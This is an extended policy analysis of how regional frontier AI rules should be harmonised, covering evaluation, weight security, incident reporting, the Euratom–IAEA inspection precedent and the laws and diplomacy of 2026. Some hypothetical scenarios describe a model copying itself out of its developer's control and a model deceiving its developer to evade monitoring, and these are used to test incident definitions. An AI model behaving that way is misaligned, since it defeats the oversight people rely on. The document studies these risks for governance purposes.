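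For each way two regions' rules could differ, an assessor can ask whether region A could still protect itself if its rule differed from region B's in that way alone. If it could, A can tolerate the difference; otherwise, the rules need to match, but only on that point. For example, if B uses different biologists to test a model, A loses nothing as long as it can see the results. But if B tests the model six months after release, A cannot protect itself, because people may already have downloaded or misused it.

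Requiring frontier-risk thresholds to match is stricter than requiring functional equivalence, the standard that the Bennett School (2026) applies to regional rules. Functional equivalence is a good reason to tolerate different methods, but two regions with the same aim and equally sincere regulation can still set thresholds so far apart that one considers a model safe while the other treats it as an emergency.

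### Seven functions of frontier governance

The table applies the question to seven things governments try to do about frontier risk. The entries are judgements, and the reasons follow.

| Function | How efforts combine | Aim | Threshold | Method | Timing | Regions that need to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best shot | Can differ | None needed | Should differ | Can differ | Any that can afford it |
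| Model evaluation | Weaker link | Match | Match | Can differ if results are comparable | Match | Those with frontier developers |
| Limits on dangerous development | Weakest link among capable regions | Match | Match | Can differ if others can check | Match | Those with frontier developers or large data centres |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link among places that hold a copy | Match | Match on a minimum | Can differ | Match: before a copy arrives | Those that hold copies |
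| Incident warning | Best shot for widespread faults, weakest link for local ones | Match | Match | Can differ | Match | All |
| Control of misuse | Close to weakest link | Match on a few dangers | Match on those dangers | Can differ | Can differ somewhat | All |
| Emergency response | Total effort, once someone has raised the alarm | Match | Match on triggers | Can differ if plans fit together | Match | All |

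Rules for *safety research* need to match the least. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in models and publishes it, every developer can use it, and laboratories are more likely to find something if they pursue different ideas. Hirshleifer's theory predicts that goods of this kind will be the most undersupplied, so governments mostly need to agree on funding and publication. The other functions cover whether developers adopt the technique.

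*Model evaluation* benefits from different methods but suffers if developers can choose among them. Suppose region A's test catches 90% of dangerous models, region B's catches 60%, and their errors are independent. A dangerous model that must pass both tests gets through 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4). If A and B accept each other's certificates, the developer can take only B's test, and the model gets through 40% of the time. Mutual recognition saves a hiring software firm money at little risk, but for frontier models it can reduce protection to that of the weaker test. Regulators can avoid this by agreeing on the level of danger that counts as failure and exchanging measurements instead of certificates.

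Limits on dangerous development are a case of Barrett's mutual restraint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares four schemes for governing frontier AI, states the aim: governments should have assurance that nobody is secretly carrying out insecure, unsafe training runs. Thresholds and timing have to match because a region that restrains itself alone gives up a lot for little protection. Its restraint may also not last. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer has already passed the same capability threshold without them. If governments reasoned the same way, one region's loose threshold would soon spread to the others.

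*Security of model weights*, the files that contain a trained model, comes closest to a pure weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one copy. A developer that stores its model in six data centres is only as secure as the least secure of them. But the developer can choose not to store a copy there, so a region can protect itself by setting conditions on where the weights may go, without asking every country to adopt its security rules. This stops working once a developer publishes the weights, which in effect releases the model in every country at once. The decision to publish therefore belongs under the rules on evaluation and limits on development.

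*Incident warning* depends on the kind of fault. If a fault appears in many countries, any one of them can warn the rest, so the quality of the warning depends on the most alert regulator. If it appears in only one country, only that country can report it. Since no one knows in advance where a fault will appear first, every region needs somebody who can recognise an incident and knows whom to call. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that thresholds for international escalation work only if it is clear what counts as an incident, including a pattern of small ones, and who can see which data at each point.

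Health and nuclear safety offer models for shared incident-reporting rules. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing a possible international health emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to debate what counts as "serious" during an incident. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a cross-border reporting system for high-risk models, using the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a precedent. Regions can agree on terms and deadlines relatively easily while keeping their own authority and forms.

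*Control of misuse* resembles a weakest-link problem because attackers can work wherever controls are weakest. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) mentions automated software development, chemistry and synthetic biology among the capabilities that malicious people anywhere could misuse, with effects in other countries. A developer's safeguards protect every region if the model refuses dangerous requests everywhere. Local controls, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA, matter most when those safeguards miss something or when users can remove them from a published model.

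The shared list of dangers should be short. Most governments would agree to include attacks on hospitals or power grids and weapons that could cause mass casualties. Some would also like to classify criticism of themselves as misuse, and a treaty that required police everywhere to cooperate against "misuse" in general would help them. Regions should keep their own rules on speech.

Emergency response has had the least attention. Mengesha finds that the safety policies of frontier developers concentrate on prevention and do little to prepare them to coordinate with others when prevention fails. In one of the paper's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further, and no one is sure how dangerous it is. Organisations that plan separately for such a case may duplicate each other's work, choose incompatible procedures or all leave the same gap.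 If one region plans to cut off the model's cloud access and another plans to keep it running under observation, the two plans can undermine each other even though each is reasonable.

Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios. They would state what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and clashes, and participants could lose a bond if they failed to act on their own triggers. Companies have reasons to resist, since a written trigger limits their freedom and vagueness helps them in negotiations. Mengesha thinks transparency could improve coordination considerably even without a legal commitment. That seems plausible for clashes between plans, which the parties would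 want to fix once they saw them, but less so for triggers that would make a company lose its lead.

### Regions with developers and regions without

The formula also shows why a region's obligations should depend on what happens there. If only two of the five regions have frontier developers, the risk from dangerous development is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and a perfect licensing law in any of the other three would not change it. But misuse can start in any of the five, and the first sign of a fault can appear in any of them too.

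Assessments of ASEAN's guide or the African Union's strategy should therefore give little weight to the lack of a licence for large training runs. The lack of an incident contact, or of a plan for cutting off a dangerous service, is a more serious gap. For the EU, the United States and China, rules on development should count for more than these response measures, because differences between their development rules affect everyone.

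Data centres complicate this division. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, argues that oversight of computing needs a harmonised international approach, partly because customers could otherwise move to avoid it. A region with very large data centres but no AI company therefore belongs with the regions that develop AI. Its officials would also gain access to foreign companies' most valuable secrets, and the paper warns that governments would have strong incentives to misuse that access.

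Poorer regions may struggle even with the functions that require every region to take part. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed countries on six dimensions and found the most progress in setting up institutions, while evaluation, verification and accountability lagged. High-income countries were better prepared overall. Reducing risk by a given amount is worth about the same wherever it happens, so this gap is a reason for rich regions to fund incident offices in poor ones. Doing so would probably cost them less than adding another layer of rules at home.

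### Proposals for what to internationalise

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares nine policy areas on four questions: whether harms cross borders, whether companies can escape the rules by moving, whether some countries lack the capacity to govern the area, and whether the rules or systems need to work together.

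| Strong benefits from internationalisation | Lower or mixed benefits |
|---|---|
| Oversight of computing providers | Data privacy |
| Content provenance (records of where content came from) | Data provenance |
| Model evaluations | Distribution of chips |
| Incident monitoring | Bias mitigation |
| Risk management protocols | |

The results fit the seven functions fairly well. Evaluations and incidents are in the left column, and bias, where most of the harm stays within one country, is in the right. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organisations that worked on the paper, recommends leaving the areas in the right column to national governments or to lighter forms of cooperation.

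A strong case for internationalising an area does not by itself justify identical rules. Content provenance probably needs a common file format but not a common law on who must use it. Risk management protocols can differ in detail if companies report the same results. The paper's classification identifies which subjects deserve an international meeting, but an assessor still has to decide which of the four respects the meeting should settle.

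*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to enforce common minimum standards while letting each jurisdiction choose its own regulatory mechanism. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, auditing whether each had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them.

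Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground airlines, but the US regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the EU have related policies. Countries therefore have a strong reason to meet the standard even though nobody forces them to.

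The proposal also addresses the usual weakness of sanctions, that each government would rather leave it to others to impose them. To be certified, countries would have to write the trade restrictions into their own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to stop it. For countries too small to maintain an expert regulator, the organisation could monitor firms directly at the government's request.

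Trager and colleagues acknowledge serious difficulties. The great powers broadly agreed on aviation and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests diverge more on AI. Some might use inspections to learn what rival companies can do. If a few key markets left, others might follow, and the stronger version of the scheme could collapse.

Tracing AI through supply chains may be harder than any of these. A customs officer can tell where an aircraft is registered, but not whether a foreign model wrote some of the code that controls a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. The import ban seems most workable for direct access to models and for computing services, where a regulator can identify the supplier.

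Their suggested licensing threshold also quickly became outdated. In 2023, they gave training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations as an example, expecting that the figure would need adjusting, and many ordinary models have since passed it. Regions that want matching thresholds need a shared procedure for changing them as well as a shared number.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would apply above an agreed computing threshold. A network of national safety institutes would have the power to pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. One treaty would then cover both thresholds and timing, as the analysis of dangerous development requires, but the leading countries would have to give up far more control than they would under certification.

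Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that the United States and China would accept common standards. Such standards require outsiders to see confidential weights and training processes, or at least the institutions that oversee them, which Leicht thinks is politically unacceptable to both countries. The objection is strongest against limits on development, because a government has to know what a rival is training. It hardly applies to a shared incident vocabulary or an emergency telephone line, so disagreement about development limits is a poor reason to postpone these measures.

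There is also a more general case for keeping the list of matching rules short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts the need to deal with cross-border harms but notes that coordination constrains sovereignty, reduces experimentation, can take years of negotiation and leaves countries less room to fit rules to their own culture and institutions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, found from the history of other regimes that a central body could be efficient and politically powerful, but also slow and brittle. The four-respect test limits the risk of every region making the same mistake, since regions that keep their own methods may notice that a shared threshold is too lax.

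### Nuclear inspections in Western Europe

The closest precedent for a regional system within a global safety regime is nuclear inspection in Western Europe. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to make them. Someone had to verify this, and both Euratom, the nuclear agency of the six Common Market countries, and the IAEA, a global body, already had inspectors.

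Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, describes the dispute from his own time as a US negotiator. The Soviets wanted IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which already had the bomb. West Germany and Italy refused, partly because some inspectors might be Soviet nationals. The two countries were also unsure whether to give up nuclear weapons for good. A 1965 US draft tried to please everyone by calling for IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", but it didn't specify who would decide what was equivalent. The 1966 draft left inspection out.

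An American official suggested that Euratom's inspectors act like a company's own bookkeepers and the IAEA's like the outside accountants who check the books. This did not persuade West Germany and Italy at first. During informal talks in Geneva, the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev proposed letting countries accept IAEA inspection "either individually or together with other states", so that Euratom's members could negotiate as a group without the treaty mentioning Euratom. Neither the American nor the Soviet delegation had permission to change its position, so each reported the joint draft to its capital as the other side's idea. The two governments presented an agreed text in January 1968.

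Euratom's non-nuclear members signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until they had acceptable terms from the IAEA. Fischer, in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an explanation by an IAEA official, dates those negotiations from November 1971 to July 1972. The IAEA had a lot at stake, since the agreement would cover more than half of the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons. The terms appear in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement* (1973):

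- The aim is the same as elsewhere, namely to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The negotiators started from the 111 standard provisions that the IAEA used for other countries.
- The units and thresholds are fixed. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, for example, an "effective kilogram" is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kg at 20% counts as one (25 × 0.2²).
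- Euratom collects the plants' reports, keeps the accounts and sends the IAEA monthly updates in an agreed format.
- The IAEA checks Euratom's findings and makes independent measurements. It may often watch Euratom's inspectors at work instead of repeating the inspection, but it can act on its own in urgent cases that nobody foresaw.
- The agreed ceiling on IAEA inspections holds only while Euratom keeps up its own inspections, reports and coordination.
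- If the IAEA cannot verify that nothing is missing, its board can report this to the UN Security Council.

Fischer described the IAEA's checks as a "thin" layer of samples over Euratom's "fatter" one. A thin layer can still be effective. Suppose Euratom has results for 100 batches and the IAEA measures 20 of them, chosen at random. If ten results were false, the IAEA would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one were false, the chance would be 20%. Random sampling therefore deters systematic cheating better than a single theft, and it depends on the IAEA choosing the batches at random and measuring them itself.

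To protect secrets, the agreement also let Euratom ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive plant designs on site, without taking copies. Euratom could object to particular inspectors, which addressed the worry about Soviet nationals, but if it kept refusing them, the matter would go to the IAEA's board. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement to let foreign experts test a model in a secure room without handing over its weights, which would meet part of Leicht's objection.

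Of the four respects, the aim, thresholds and reporting times matched, while Euratom kept its own inspectors and part of the method. This division fits the function-by-function test for a problem where a single diversion is enough to cause harm. Euratom gained acceptance by opening its findings to a sceptical outsider and accepting that its lighter treatment would last only as long as it did its share, not by declaring its system equivalent.

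The precedent is weaker in three ways. Dangerous capability in a model can't be weighed the way nuclear material can, so a second team testing the same model might get a different result without anyone having cheated. The IAEA already existed, while no comparable body for AI has inspectors to supply the thin layer. Most importantly, the treaty exempted the countries with the most dangerous technology from required inspections. The Soviets refused inspection even of their peaceful plants, and NTI notes that France and Britain have separate agreements with the IAEA. The exemption was tolerable because the treaty was meant to stop weapons from spreading to new countries, but an AI agreement that exempted the United States and China would leave out the developers whose rules matter most.

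The agreement was also slow to take effect, entering into force in 1977, twelve years after the first US draft. Regional AI bodies could start on the easier parts of a similar arrangement without a treaty, by keeping the working papers of their model evaluations and letting another region's testers rerun a random sample.

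## How far frontier rules diverge in late 2026

The EU, California, New York and South Korea now have laws aimed at developers of frontier models. China relies on general rules for AI services and cybersecurity, plus voluntary frameworks for frontier risk. If carelessness in one region can endanger the others, a few of the differences between these rules deserve most of the attention. A difference is cosmetic if a developer can satisfy both rules with the same work, wasteful if it creates extra work that makes nobody safer, and dangerous if it lets a risky model escape scrutiny or keeps a warning from someone who could have acted on it.

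### Computing thresholds

All four laws use the amount of computation in a model's training as a rough sign of how capable it may be. They count this in operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

| Jurisdiction | Models in scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest the classification | Duties apply and fines are possible |
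| California | More than 10²⁶, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| New York | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶, plus risk criteria | In force, but the detailed safety rules were still a draft in August |

The American thresholds are in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Korean figure comes from *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Whether a threshold is "more than" or "at least" 10²⁶ makes no practical difference.

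The tenfold gap between the EU's computing threshold and the others affects the largest developers only briefly. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that pace a developer crosses the gap in about a year and a half. The gap matters more to companies just behind the frontier. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it has no duties under the two American laws.

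The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice say in their statement, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, let developers contest their classification quickly, or consider capabilities as well as compute.

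Training compute is also an imperfect sign of danger. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's V3, a strong Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below every threshold in the table. The Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk on other grounds, but California and New York have no equivalent power in their definitions of a frontier model. Adopting the same compute threshold everywhere would not close this potentially dangerous gap.

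Rules can also differ in scope when the numbers are identical. Suppose a company takes an open model that another developer trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it. California adds later fine-tuning to the original run, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ and puts the model in scope. However, the law also refers to the computing that the developer itself "has used", so a lawyer could argue that the first run should not count. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if it adds more than a third of the original computing. Here the company adds 22%, so it probably would not count as the provider, even though the original model is far above the EU's threshold.

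Korea shows the same problem. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no domestic or foreign model met the 10²⁶ standard, though Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 took more than 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Korean officials may not have trusted outside estimates, or they may also have been applying the risk criteria. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft rules as requiring both computing and risk criteria in one place, and either of them in another. If a model has to meet both, Korea could leave out a model that California covers. This would matter most for a Korean developer that sells only at home, because no other law would apply.

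The thresholds will also change separately. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review its definitions every year and take international standards into account. New York's new oversight office will recommend changes in annual reports from 2028. There is no common procedure for these updates, so thresholds that match today may not match in 2028.

### What counts as an incident

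New York passed a frontier AI law in 2025, then replaced it with one much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws now require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone with a biological weapon.

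The best-known remaining difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls this a marked departure that creates another unique state standard. The difference matters little in practice. Both states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, so a company can send one report to both offices by New York's deadline.

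The AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report has seven parts, including the chain of events and the company's recommendations to officials. It takes more work than the American form, but a company could write the longer report once and shorten it for the United States.

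The definitions of an incident differ in more important ways than the deadlines. The table applies them to four invented events.

| Event | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No duty | No duty |
| Attackers use the stolen weights against a hospital and a patient dies | 10 days, or 2 if the disruption is serious and irreversible | 15 days | 72 hours |
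| A paying customer uses the model for the same attack, and a patient dies | 10 days, or 2 | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Probably no duty | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |

In the first event, both American laws count stolen weights as an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. This difference is dangerous because the best time to warn others about a stolen model is before anyone uses it. It is also hard to blame on regional variety. New York's 2025 version would have covered stolen weights if the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but New York lost this early warning when it adopted California's definition.

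The third row differs from the second because the customer had permission to use the model. Without a theft or a loss of control, the American laws require harm from a catastrophic risk, and one death is far below the threshold of 50. The fourth row shows a gap in the European code, whose deadlines all depend on some harm or breach. A model that evades its monitors without copying itself may cause neither, though the AI Office might learn of it later from the developer's updated risk assessment. The American text is better for early warning of losing control of a model, but the European one is more useful against theft. Each side could close its gap by adding a sentence from the other's text.

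Korea's draft notice on AI safety obligations gives developers seven days to report a serious incident to the science ministry. It would also require a first report on safety measures within three months and annual updates. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* dates the law and its main decree to 22 January 2026, but the detailed notice has taken longer. In August, BSA, the software industry's lobby group, asked the ministry to hold the notice back until a wider revision of the law was complete (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026). Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had promised to suspend fines for a time. Until the notice is final, the Korean deadline leaves developers somewhat uncertain and gives the ministry little assurance that it will be told about incidents.

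In both California and New York, the state office can let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. This is a form of the recognition described earlier for test results, but it covers only US federal rules, so neither office can accept a report written for the EU or for the other state.

### China's frontier risk frameworks

China has no computing threshold. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public in China, and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it there. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally would therefore have no duties under these rules. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

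Chinese institutions have written about frontier risk in terms that Western officials would recognise. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for developers, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs safeguards before release, and a model that crosses a red line should not go ahead. In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of its own AI safety framework, which is also voluntary and covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

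China has the shortest incident-reporting deadline in this comparison. Under rules in force since November 2025, ordinary network operators have four hours to report a cybersecurity incident of at least "relatively major" severity to the provincial internet regulator. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Officials grade incidents mainly by measures such as outage length, the number of people whose data leaked and the money lost, so it is unclear whether the theft of a model's weights would qualify if none of these were large.

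The Chinese frameworks seem to apply the norm differently without removing its core, using different means to pursue a similar aim. Foreigners would worry less that the red lines are voluntary if they could see whether developers respected them. Today, foreigners rely mostly on what the developers choose to publish.

### One theft, followed through the rules

Suppose a San Francisco developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the EU code and sells access to the model in Europe, New York and South Korea, but not in China. On Monday 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that someone has copied the weights.

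The model is in scope in all four jurisdictions with frontier laws, leaving aside Korea's risk criteria. But the theft clearly triggers a reporting deadline only in the EU, where the AI Office should have a report by 6 March. Korea's science ministry would have one by 8 March if the final notice keeps the draft's seven-day deadline and treats the theft as serious. California and New York have no right to a report. If the developer's shares trade in the United States, it must tell investors within four business days of deciding that the theft is material to them, so shareholders could learn of the theft even if state AI safety officials do not.

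On 13 March, attackers use the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers in Nairobi, and a patient dies. At 10 a.m. on 15 March, the company recognises its model in the attack. The deadlines are now as follows:

- 10 a.m. on 16 March: If the company finds an imminent risk of further death or serious injury, both American laws require it to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
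- 17 March: The AI Office receives a report if the disruption was serious and irreversible.
- 10 a.m. on 18 March: New York's oversight office receives a report.
- 22 March: Korea's science ministry receives one, under the draft rules.
- 25 March: The AI Office receives a report on the death, if it has not already had one.
- 30 March: California's Office of Emergency Services receives a report, 12 days after New York.

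No Kenyan authority is on the list. The hospital knows it was attacked, but nobody has to tell it or its government that the attackers had a stolen frontier model. The AI Office may have known about the theft for a week before the attack, but it can share confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality agreement. California may forward reports to its own state bodies and the US federal government. New York may forward them to "other governmental entities", and it is unclear whether these include foreign ones. Both states also publish annual summaries, but Kenyan officials would have to wait until January 2028 for an anonymised total.

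This is the most dangerous gap in the comparison, and it would remain even if every deadline were 72 hours. A second hospital could have disconnected its systems if it had heard on 6 March. The order of the other reports hardly affects the outcome, because the patient dies before they are due.

If the stolen model belongs to a Chinese developer that publishes nothing in Europe or the United States, a provincial regulator in China might hear within four hours, but no foreign office has a right to be told. If the company never connects the attack with its model, nobody gets a second report under any of these laws, because every deadline depends on what the developer knows.

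### The OECD's common reporting framework

A shared form would make it easier to pass on such warnings. The OECD published one in February 2025, after agreeing on definitions the year before. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. By these definitions, the theft on 1 March is a hazard, and the attack on 13 March is an incident.

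The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The criteria cover the event itself, the kind and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the system's data, model and task. The OECD chose them by comparing its own system for classifying AI with existing databases of AI incidents and product recalls. Because the criteria don't assume any particular law, officials in Kenya and California could both fill in the form.

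No regulator of frontier models seems to use the OECD framework. The EU has come closest. In draft guidance on high-risk AI, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it seeks to align its incident monitoring with the framework "wherever possible". But the guidance excludes general-purpose models, and the high-risk duties have not started yet. Frontier models have a separate EU template, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes as following the code of practice. California and New York each set up their own channel for reports with four items.

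The differences between these forms are easy to fix. Most of the seven parts of the EU's first report fit clearly under the OECD criteria. One exception is the company's advice to officials, which is about the response rather than the event. The American forms cover much less, so a regulator abroad would receive a date and a paragraph and have to ask for the rest. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that technical cooperation of this kind need not wait for political agreement. However, a form cannot create a duty to send it to anyone, and the lack of such a duty was the problem for the Nairobi hospital.

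### The measurement network and its joint tests

Regulators also need to understand one another's test results. The main body working on this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025. Its ten founding members were Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea from the Asia-Pacific; Britain, France and the EU from Europe; Canada and the United States from North America; and Kenya from Africa. The founding members included no Latin American country and did not include China, which has some of the strongest developers outside the United States.

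The network has repeatedly had different institutes run the same tests. In the first exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts about a text it was given, and on several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A government that sets a pass mark therefore has to specify how testers should prepare the questions and score the answers.

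For the second exercise, in 2025, Singapore led nine participants in testing two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Mandarin. This was separate from Singapore's own tests in Asia-Pacific languages. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break through safeguards. AI models and people then judged whether the answers were acceptable. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judges both varied by language and type of harm. The network concluded that testers need culturally suitable translations and clearer instructions for human judges.

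An AI judge that is less accurate in one language than another can hide a real difference in safety. In a hypothetical case, a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of dangerous requests in English and 15% in Kiswahili. The judge recognises 90% of the unsafe English answers but only 60% of the Kiswahili ones. It therefore records a rate of 9% in both languages (0.9 × 10% and 0.6 × 15%), and a regulator wrongly concludes that the model is equally safe in Nairobi and London.

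The third exercise, also in 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. Singapore led the testing for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the testing for cybersecurity. Participants focused on how to test agents rather than on comparing models, because such testing was still new.

These exercises support letting regions keep different methods, provided they regularly test the same model and compare answers. Kenya's participation improved the tests, since few institutes elsewhere could have judged Kiswahili answers. But the network exists to improve measurement. It cannot stop a release or require a developer to hand over a model, and testers without access to the most advanced models have to practise on other models.

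### Access restrictions and political statements

In June 2026, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic complied by suspending access to the most advanced version of one model, according to Expansión's *Países del G7 aumentan la presión sobre OpenAI, Anthropic y otras tecnológicas* (2026). The concern was that Mythos, which Anthropic developed to find flaws in code, could strengthen attacks on the systems it was meant to protect.

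G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days later. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report, describes talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, partly to build cyber defences. The scheme could help its members protect themselves against attacks, but access would depend on a country's relations with Washington, and the countries most in need of warnings and defences might not qualify. An order against foreign nationals could also shut out foreign safety testers unless the government exempted them.

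Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, expected the summit to soften its references to governance. The White House had issued an order on 2 June that addressed dangerous models without imposing mandatory rules on developers. The EU proposed ways to reduce its dependence on American technology the next day, and Canada announced a strategy built on alliances. Scott also reported that the United States opposed multilateral agreements that might weaken its industrial lead. In its joint statement, the G7 did promise closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

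In May, G7 ministers agreed to further talks on understanding one another's risk assessments, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with the G7 a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

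The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October. According to 春夏冬's report of the chair's statement, ministers saw a need for coordinated and convergent approaches to understanding, identifying and sharing information about frontier risks and incidents. The statement names malicious cyber activity, chemical and biological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and it covers measures before and after release. It recommends using existing work, including the measurement network, standards bodies and the Hiroshima reporting framework, which leaves Canada's proposed board without clear support.

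Jiji Press described the result as an agreement to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods of assessing risk. The statement itself was more tentative, with a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work as only one option. Four separate G7 groups, covering digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, currently handle AI security. The statement set no common deadline or form for reporting incidents. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea attended only the discussion on protecting young people. The security discussion was for the G7 and the OECD, so it did not include Kenya, a founding member of the measurement network.

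On 9 November, governments and companies issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) opens with a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Six countries are a small start on incident warning, which needs every region to take part.

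The United States and China have instead talked directly. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, without giving details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but neither side mentioned it in its written statements. The incident channel could be the most useful result, because it would connect the two countries with the most advanced developers, but its value depends on what each government promises to report, and neither has published that.

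According to Al Jazeera, António Guterres made a much broader request on 23 November, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. A year is very short for a treaty, but it might be enough to agree on an incident form and a list of national contacts.

### Adaptation or rivalry

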